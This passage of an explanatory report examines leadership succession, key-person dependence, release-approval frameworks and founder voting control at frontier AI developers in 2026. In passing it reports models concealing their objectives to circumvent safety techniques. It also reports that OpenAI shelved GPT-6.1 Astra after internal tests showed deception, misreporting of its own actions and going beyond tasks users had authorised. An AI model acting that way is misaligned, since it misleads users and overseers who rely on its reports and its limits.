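# Leadership succession and key-person dependence in AI developers' safety governance

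## What does it mean for AI safety to depend on a few people?

Leadership succession in AI safety governance concerns who makes the final decision on whether a powerful AI system is safe, and what happens to that authority when those people leave, fall ill or stay too long. Founder-led companies of every kind have a succession problem, but the stakes are higher at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because a bad judgement could seriously harm people who never bought the product.

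A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A model is a very large computer program, and training adjusts it using huge amounts of text and other data until it can write, reason and operate software. Products such as ChatGPT run on these models. The main developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta, the owner of Facebook; SpaceX, the rocket company that owns Elon Musk's laboratory xAI; and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Some of them describe the dangers of AI in strong terms. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

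### Why tests do not settle a safety decision

A *safety decision* is a decision to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model because of the harm it could do. OpenAI made one in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. In an essay covered in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

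Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Its staff write several hundred questions about laboratory work, and the model answers 70% of them correctly, compared with 60% for trained biologists. That result leaves nearly all of the developer's question unanswered. Growing a virus takes much more than answering questions, so somebody has to guess how much the model's written skill would help an amateur in the lab. The testers may have missed a way of prompting the model that produces better answers. The filters that block dangerous requests will sometimes fail, and nobody knows how often until the public starts trying to get past them. More testing can reduce these uncertainties, but it can't settle how much risk a company may impose on strangers. Even if the staff worked out that the chance of disaster was one in a thousand per year,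 someone would still have to decide whether that was too high, given what the model might do for medicine.

Developers try to settle part of this in advance by publishing a *safety framework*, which sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Someone still has to judge whether a particular model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, and companies differ in who makes the final judgment.

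Testing may also become less informative. Anthropic told investors that its models have got better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Its ability to measure how aligned they are (roughly, how far they pursue what their developers intend) "may decline as a result", Nolan reported. The company also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list whatever might go wrong in a prospectus, partly for legal protection against shareholders who might later say they weren't warned, so these statements shouldn't be read as forecasts. Still, a model that hides its objectives is a specific way for a test to fail, and if it becomes common, developers will have to use personal judgement where they now rely on measurement.

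### Chief executives, boards and votes

The *chief executive* sets a company's priorities, hires and dismisses its senior staff, and answers for the result. A *board of directors* is a small group that appoints the chief executive, supervises from a distance, and can dismiss them. But a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may lack the practical power to keep them out. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

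Shareholders own the company, and in a *shareholder vote* they elect directors and decide certain large matters such as mergers. They don't vote on whether to release a model. They influence safety decisions indirectly, by electing the directors, who choose the chief executive, who (or someone lower down) makes the decision. In the simplest arrangement each share carries one vote, so owning most of a company means controlling it. Companies can also issue shares with extra votes or with none, and then owning most of the company doesn't guarantee control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which leaves public shareholders with 49.9% however many shares they buy.

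The chain can also start with a body other than the shareholders. A non-profit foundation appoints and removes OpenAI's directors, and so indirectly its chief executive. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board.

Both companies are *public benefit corporations*. An ordinary company's directors work mainly for its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh a public purpose written into the company's founding document. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes this duty as balancing stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty doesn't specify how much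 weight each gets, so directors who delay a model for a year and directors who release it tomorrow could both claim to have met it. The legal form therefore allows leaders to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to, and in that sense it makes it matter more who leads the company.

### What key-person dependence is

An organisation has *key-person dependence* when its work or judgement would suffer badly if one person, or a very few, left or became unfit. Job titles only roughly indicate who those people are. Altman remains chief executive of OpenAI, but by August 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, was running the company day to day, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, which drew on reporting by The Verge. An organisation can depend just as heavily on a scientist unknown to the public, if she is the only one who can tell whether a bad test result reflects a real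 problem or a flaw in the test.

Companies openly admit that their business depends on a few people. SpaceX called Musk the "driving force" behind its growth and success in a filing, and it carries no key-person insurance, which would pay the company if he died or couldn't work, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Meta has warned investors that losing Mark Zuckerberg could materially harm its operations. Neither company has made clear who would take over, according to NDTV's *After Nvidia Fallout, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg Face A Succession Question*. These warnings are about strategy, operations and market confidence. They are good evidence that each company depends on one man, but only indirect evidence about safety, because a company could depend on its founder for vision and fundraising while a capable group tested its models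 without him.

There is still a serious case for relying on a few people. A founder who cares about safety and can't be outvoted can hold back a profitable model even if customers and investors protest. Anthropic makes roughly this argument for its own founders, whom it describes as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase that the NDTV opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* quotes with some scorn. Conventional oversight can fail too. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, Whitehead concedes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. She objects to founder control because it treats individual judgement as the final line of defence against a technology whose risks nobody understands well. Altman, who helps lead the industry, raised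 a related worry in September 2026, when he named concentrated power and loss of human control as the two ways AI could go very badly, as Revell reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (2026).

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The argument for founders is about particular people as they are now. It may be entirely right about them in 2026 and still not apply to the same people in 2046, or to whoever holds their posts by then.

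### Three ways it can go wrong

Imagine a frontier developer, Tarn, whose safety framework amounts to a single rule that the chief executive must approve every release. Ruth Okell has held the post for nine years and is good at it. She knows which test teams overstate their findings and which understate them. She has twice held back a model that sales staff had already promised to customers.

Okell has a stroke ten days before a new model is due out. The board makes the finance chief acting chief executive, which gives him the power of approval and a 400-page test report that he isn't trained to read. He can let the launch date stand, since nobody has explicitly told him to stop it. Or he can freeze everything, but that would also block a repair for the model already in public use, because repairs need approval too. Tarn has *suddenly lost* its key person, and the result could be a reckless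 release or a harmful delay.

Boards do turn to the finance chief in real life. When Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, amid reports about his private life, the board appointed its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*. Nvidia's new chairman could say that the product roadmap would continue without interruption. A deputy can follow a written roadmap, but Okell had never written down how to judge which test team to believe.

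Now suppose that the stroke never happens and Okell stays another twelve years. In that time her staff have brought her thirty warnings, and all but one were false alarms. She now reads only the two-page summary. The colleagues who used to argue with her have gone, and she has replaced them with people she finds easier. The next warning concerns a model that behaves well in tests and strangely outside them. It looks like the false alarms, and she approves the release in twenty minutes. Nobody at Tarn notices a problem, because every step of the procedure was followed. Here the *person stays but judges worse*, which is called *leader decline*. A leader's judgement can worsen through ageing, illness or long *tenure*, meaning time in the post. Tenure is distinct from age, and Okell could still be only 52 after all those years in her post. How often leaders decline in this way, and from what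 point, is a question for research on ageing and on long-serving executives.

Or suppose that Okell retires in good health after a six-month handover to Piers Lund, who is able, rested and fully briefed. From the next test report, he estimates a 1 in 200 chance that somebody will use the model to cause a disaster within a year, as Okell would have. She would have held the model back at that level of risk, but Lund releases it because he believes that a less careful rival will otherwise take the market. The *successor holds different values*, and the framework leaves the decision to his discretion, so the outcome changes even though the handover went well and his reasoning about the facts was sound. Lund could equally have been more cautious than Okell, so whether this counts as a failure depends on whose values were better. Anthropic clearly regards such a change as a danger in its own case.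 Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that the company warned investors that departures of senior executives might cause it to drift from its mission, which could damage the culture it credits for its success.

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. If Tarn had trained a deputy to sit in on every release decision, it would have had someone ready in March, but Okell's slow decline would have continued. A limit on her tenure would have shortened that decline but brought Lund in sooner. Special shares that let her pick her successor might have kept Lund out, but they would have left nobody able to remove Okell.

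### How old the leaders are

| Developer | Leader | Born | Took charge | Years in charge by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 1985 | 2019 | 7 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 1983 | 2021 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | 1976 | 2010 | 16 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1984 | 2004 | 22 |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Elon Musk | 1971 | 2002 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | 1985 | 2023 | 3 |

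Altman's seven years include the few days in 2023 when he was out of office. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has led the merged Google DeepMind since 2023. He has become a public voice on safety testing, and his July 2026 essay proposed a US-led standards body for AI, as Rubio-Licht noted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). But he runs one part of a larger company, and Google's management could replace him. Musk has spent most of his long tenure running a rocket company. He launched SpaceX in 2002, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), founded xAI only in 2023, and brought it into SpaceX through a deal on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes a letter in which a shareholder group complained of an "exodus" of xAI's other co-founders after the deal.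 If anything, their departure leaves the laboratory more dependent on Musk.

Four of these six leaders are in their early forties, Hassabis is 50 and Musk is 55, so their ages give no reason to doubt their judgement today. Long tenure is already a question at Meta and SpaceX, while any of the companies could suddenly lose its leader to an accident or scandal. Meta tells its investors that Zuckerberg and other senior managers take part in high-risk activities such as combat sports and extreme sports, according to Prensa Libre's *Tesla, Nvidia y Meta*.

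Ageing matters mainly because it affects how long these leaders will keep control. Musk turns 75 in 2046, Hassabis in 2051, Amodei in 2058, Zuckerberg in 2059, and Altman and Liang in 2060. If Zuckerberg still runs Meta at that age, he will have done so for 55 years. The people who share power with Amodei at Anthropic are mostly younger than he is. Four of his six co-founders were between 34 and 42 in October 2026, according to Mint's *IPO*, and the youngest of those four, Christopher Olah, won't be 75 until about 2067. How much this matters for safety also depends on how fast AI develops. If the most dangerous releases come within ten years, four of the six leaders in the table will be under 55 when they face them, and a stroke, a scandal or a long run of false alarms is likelier to cause trouble than old age.

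## Who decides whether a new model is safe enough?

Losing a senior leader to illness or scandal affects an AI company's release of a model only if that person had to approve it. The companies' safety frameworks are the best public evidence of who must approve a release. Most describe a similar process in which staff test the model, someone writes up the risk, a group gives advice and someone decides. But they tend to list posts and committees without naming the people in them, so a company can follow its framework fully without outsiders knowing who approved the release.

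### OpenAI

Two overlapping documents cover releases at OpenAI. The *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

The Preparedness Framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the framework's higher risk level, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems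 without a person guiding each step.

When OpenAI trains a new model, its staff start with tests whose scores are proxies for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. Some of these tests can rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so the staff also weigh evidence from expert attackers and outside evaluators. They treat the results of any one round of testing as a minimum for what the model can do, since users may later find ways to make it do more. Whether the model has crossed a threshold is ultimately a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so even this first step involves discretion.

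Which staff exercise that discretion is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI says the team still exists.

The case then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company. They review whether the safeguards are strong enough and can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections, but they can't block a release themselves. Their advice goes to what OpenAI calls "OpenAI Leadership" for a final decision. As Stokel-Walker points out, this means one person, either the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place.

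So the last step at OpenAI depends on one person. The framework allows for a stand-in but doesn't name one, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the stand-in is Greg Brockman, the company's president. OpenAI is still better placed than the imaginary Tarn, as long as Altman designates somebody while he is well. If he doesn't, the power to approve releases would pass to whomever the board made acting chief executive, as it did at Tarn.

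Altman's decision isn't quite final, because the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. It is less clear how reliably cases reach the committee, or even the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) leaves open who takes part. It says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so somebody has to choose which cases the group sees.

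The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't specify who approves a release and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. It does list seven officials and bodies, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework itself.

### Anthropic and the Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic divides its most important safety decisions between two people. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, requires the company to have a *Responsible Scaling Officer*, a staff member responsible for putting the policy into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of rule-breaking and settles disputes about what the policy means.

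Most of the process centers on a *risk report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Internal specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the training and release plans that depend on it can go ahead. The board and the *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which elects most of the board's members, learn of the decision afterwards.

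Anthropic can release a model between two risk reports. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but the requirement that both Amodei and the officer approve applies to the risk reports. For a release between reports, the clearest authority in the policy is the officer's general duty to approve such decisions, so approval may well rest with one person.

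The board must approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust. The board and the trust must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors already offer similar ones. This check is sensible, since any company that wants to release a model can point to a competitor. But it applies only when the argument "plays a major role" in the decision, and the officer interprets the policy. An officer could decide in good faith that a report doesn't need to go to the board, even though the directors would have wanted to see it.

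The policy doesn't name the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of its seven co-founders, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan probably still held it in early 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) listed those who could veto a big advance as "the CSO, CEO, board and LTBT", and CSO is Kaplan's title. Mowshowitz thought the policy bound the company very little. He argued that "the central principle is trust" because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

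If Kaplan is still the officer, he and Amodei, both Anthropic founders, give the two approvals, and with five colleagues they also hold the majority of general shareholder votes. The arrangement protects Anthropic reasonably well against a sudden loss, because somebody who knows the material would remain if Amodei fell ill, but it protects much less against a mistake both men would make. The policy's governance section provides no deputy for either of them and no rule for what happens if they disagree. Anthropic promises to maintain the officer's post but sets no deadline for filling it.

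Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer, or to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it. These channels don't help an employee who thinks Amodei and the officer followed every step but misjudged the risk, though at least 200 employees see the full report and can argue about it. The trust has a stronger tool, because since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers requires the trust's approval, according to the policy's change history.

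Amodei and the officer could misjudge the risk. In that change history, Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The more subjective the assessment, the more it matters who holds those two positions.

### Google DeepMind

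Google DeepMind gives the decision to a committee. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is built around *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Staff test for these levels throughout a model's life, involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". When a model reaches a critical capability level, staff improve the safeguards and write a *safety case*, a checkable argument that they have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. According to the website ConductAtlas, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release.

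The phrase leaves unclear who sits on that body and whether Demis Hassabis can overrule it. The framework's February 2025 version at least gave examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council inside Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) Version 3.1 added a governance section, but the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

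Google DeepMind's committee could keep working after losing a member, so the company looks the least exposed of the three to a sudden departure. The committee could still depend on one member whose technical opinion the others always follow, and nobody outside the company would know.

| Decision | Who drafts or advises | Who decides | Rests on one person? | Deputy in the document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
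| OpenAI: release | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive | Yes | A designated person, not named |
| Anthropic: risk report | Internal specialists and reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No, two people | None for either |
| Anthropic: release between reports | Internal specialists | Responsible Scaling Officer | Probably | None |
| Google DeepMind: release | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not on paper | Depends on the body's membership |

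### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

The evaluation non-profit METR has compared twelve developers' frameworks, including those of Meta and xAI. Meta's 2025 framework has a leadership team decide whether to approve a model, ask for more testing or demand more safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" to areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so one employee may be responsible for a whole category of harm. The frameworks' wording probably matters less at these two companies than elsewhere, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can replace whoever makes the decision.

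METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, none of which is Chinese. Outsiders therefore largely have to guess who approves a release at DeepSeek, and the obvious guess is its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

### How the frameworks score

Vague lines of authority are common across the industry. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

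Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best existing practices among the twelve would score 54%. The gap between the median and best practice is widest in governance, which covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. A developer that adopted the best practices there would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

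Independent oversight was especially weak. The median score was 0% for having an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic got 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit, meaning staff who check whether the company follows its own rules. Stelling and colleagues also found that it often wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto, and that most developers used phrases like "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development. Commitments this vague are hard to violate, which matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

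These scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer with a detailed document that everybody ignores would outscore one with a terse document and excellent habits. The scoring is partly subjective. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this one, so a developer could fairly reply that it never accepted the standard. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that the company replaced two months later.

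The criterion on which Anthropic did so well rewards a company for having a risk executive. Such an executive makes it easier to hold somebody responsible, and may resist commercial pressure better than a committee of busy managers. But the role also makes the company dependent on one more person. A developer could score highly on this criterion even if its risk executive had wide powers, no deputy and nobody ready to take over.

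### Two decisions to hold back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. In internal tests, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

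In those reported failings, the model fell short of a standard of good behaviour that somebody at OpenAI had to set and apply, rather than crossing a capability threshold. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework only four weeks before, and OpenAI responded by preparing it for release with stronger safeguards. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

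Jain explained the decision, but neither Jain nor the company said who made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, it belonged to Altman or his designee. Altman is unlikely to have opposed it, since he had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. But he may have just accepted a unanimous recommendation from his staff, in which case the decision is evidence of a strong safety team more than of a cautious chief executive. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen under his successor.

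In an essay of 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Under Anthropic's policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide on development plans that follow from a risk report. Although his announcement is good evidence that he agreed with the delay, it is weak evidence that he made the decision alone.

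These cases count against the assumption that concentrated authority makes a company reckless. Both developers gave up time in a race they badly want to win, and no outside body is known to have forced them. A large committee with members from sales and finance might or might not have decided to go ahead, and two examples can't settle which is more likely. Companies also have good reason to publicise the models they hold back. If a chief executive overruled worried advisers and released a model in the same months, the company would not have announced the disagreement.

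Caution of this kind is also expensive, as OpenAI found when it paused training in September, and that makes it hard to sustain. In a post covered in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman called for common standards so that developers who put safety first don't lose out to those who don't. A leader who holds back a model this year may find it harder to hold one back next year if a rival has used the time to get ahead.

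Anthropic's policy used to rely less on its leaders' willingness to bear that cost. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic loosened this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. That is a reasonable worry, and the current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Otherwise, the company decides for itself whether to pause.

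After the change, more depends on who holds the two posts. In the situations the 2023 version covered, a chief executive who disliked pausing would have had to persuade the board to change the policy or break it in public. Under version 3.4, a successor to Amodei who thought his six-week delay was a mistake could, in most circumstances, let the next training run start on time without breaking any rule.

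## Who holds the votes, and what happens to them when founders leave?

Anthropic's board will choose Amodei's successor, so whether the next chief executive would accept another six-week delay depends partly on who chooses the board. At several leading AI developers, founders or trustees have far more say in choosing the board than their share of ownership would suggest.

*Voting control* means having enough shareholder votes to decide a company's ordinary shareholder resolutions, regardless of how much of the company one owns. Suppose a founder keeps 100 shares with ten votes each, and investors buy 900 shares with one vote each. She owns 10% of the company but casts 53% of the votes, so she can choose every director, while the investors bear nine-tenths of the loss if she chooses badly. But if she sold 20 of her shares and they converted to one vote each, she would fall to 47% of the votes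 and lose voting control.

Unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Anthropic's founders have a fixed percentage of the votes, which doesn't shrink when the company issues more shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the company told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, so nobody can say from experience how it will work.

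### Anthropic's five kinds of share

The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
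| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC | General matters, 50.1% in total | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

General matters include mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to NDTV Profit, Class N shares generally become Class A shares when a partner transfers them to an unrelated buyer. Google can't vote its stake on general matters, but an unrelated buyer of that stake generally could.

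The seven co-founders jointly cast the Class F vote through a company called *Founder LLC*. Each has one vote in it, and the majority directs the whole 50.1%, so any four can decide, as Protos points out. After the share sale, each founder will own about 3.2% of the Class A stock, according to Financial Express. Four founders with about 13% of that stock between them could therefore pass a resolution even if the other three and every public investor voted against it.

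That 13% may shrink a good deal. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, all seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity and can do so without losing the vote. If they give that much away, four founders could control the vote while owning less than 3% of the Class A stock.

The founders could lose control of a decision by disagreeing among themselves. If they can't agree, the Class F share's votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but if one died, the other six could split three to three. The decision would then fall to the public shareholders whom the arrangement otherwise keeps out.

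Founder LLC is a recent addition. According to The Legal 500, Anthropic's first confidential draft of the prospectus had no founder share and left control with the trust. The founders gained their majority in a later draft, before any public investor had bought a share. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and often appears in lists of its co-founders, but he isn't a member of Founder LLC. The company said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

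### What the trust can and can't do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Founder LLC and the Class A shareholders elect the other three, and because the founders have 50.1% of that vote, they effectively choose all three. Those directors will be Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and one person whom Anthropic had not yet named in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

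The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and the 2026 prospectus gives them no such power. If they lost confidence in Amodei, they would have to persuade the four directors they had elected to vote him out, or replace any who refused. Those four votes out of seven would be enough. The founders' 50.1% wouldn't help him, because the board decides who runs the company.

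This only works if the trust fills its seats. The directors it appoints became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month, and the trust still hadn't replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. He would have one in a vote on his own job, but a three-three vote wouldn't remove him anyway. The trust is supposed to outlast the founders, but its appointees lacked a working majority for about five months because it was slow to replace one director.

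The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though they must consult the chief executive on appointments, according to Whitehead. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has lost interest or fallen ill, but they could also let a determined majority change the trust's character within a year or two. The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Financial Express. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. A lack of safety expertise would matter more if the trust had to find replacements for Amodei and Kaplan, who now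 read the risk reports.

Shareholders can also overrule the trust. In May 2026, Whitehead wrote that a large enough majority of them could dissolve it without the trustees' consent. In October, loops found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which the company hadn't published. After reading the prospectus later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, and how many votes each employee has depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. A large pledge is a reasonable sign of commitment to a cause, but weak evidence that an employee would stand up to the founders.

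Founders and employees have joined forces against a board before. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to resign in the revolt that brought Altman back. Anthropic's employees would not have to rely on that threat, because they have a formal vote. If Anthropic's trust moved against a popular chief executive whose judgement had worsened, his closest colleagues and his staff would be best placed to stop the trust.

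### When a founder leaves Founder LLC

The draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September listed four ways a founder could lose membership in Founder LLC, according to The Straits Times: quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". In American company law, "cause" usually means serious misconduct.

Death and resignation are simple enough. But a founder who has a stroke and can no longer follow an argument has done none of the four things on that list, unless somebody treats the absence as quitting. A founder who comes to work every day but has gradually become a poor judge of risk hasn't done any of them either. The other members can outvote either founder, which is an advantage over a company with one controlling founder. But they can't easily take the vote away, and if an incapacitated member doesn't vote, the other six could tie.

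It is less clear whether new members can join the founder group. The September draft described founder control as winding down once two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remained. If a departing founder can pass a seat to a chosen successor, the group could renew itself indefinitely, and control might never wind down. If "successors" means something narrower, such as a legal vehicle that holds a founder's interest, the group can only shrink. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which fits the narrower meaning.

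Founder control at Anthropic is subject to a *sunset provision*, a rule that ends special voting rights after a set time or event. The provision has no set date. Lichtenberg reports that founder control ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the Class F share keeps its full 50.1%, so each departure leaves the same voting power with fewer people.

| Founders remaining | Votes needed to direct the 50.1% | Is a tie possible? |
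|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 2 | Yes, and control ends after 90 days |

With three founders left, two of them could outvote every other shareholder for decades. If those two were Dario and Daniela Amodei, voting control of a frontier developer would belong to one family rather than to the seven-member group that investors read about in 2026.

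When Class F ends, so does Class E, and the board changes too. According to KSL, directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up each year. Companies once widely adopted staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. Anthropic would need that protection more then, because outside shareholders would be casting decisive votes for the first time. The trust would keep its power over the board majority, and the founders and employees who can now overrule it together would no longer be able to. It would therefore probably be strongest when none of the people who set it up were still there to explain what they had intended.

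### How long might seven founders last?

Suppose each founder has the same chance, *p*, of still being a member at some future date, and that one founder's departure has no bearing on another's. The chance that fewer than three remain is then

(1 − *p*)⁷ + 7*p*(1 − *p*)⁶ + 21*p*²(1 − *p*)⁵

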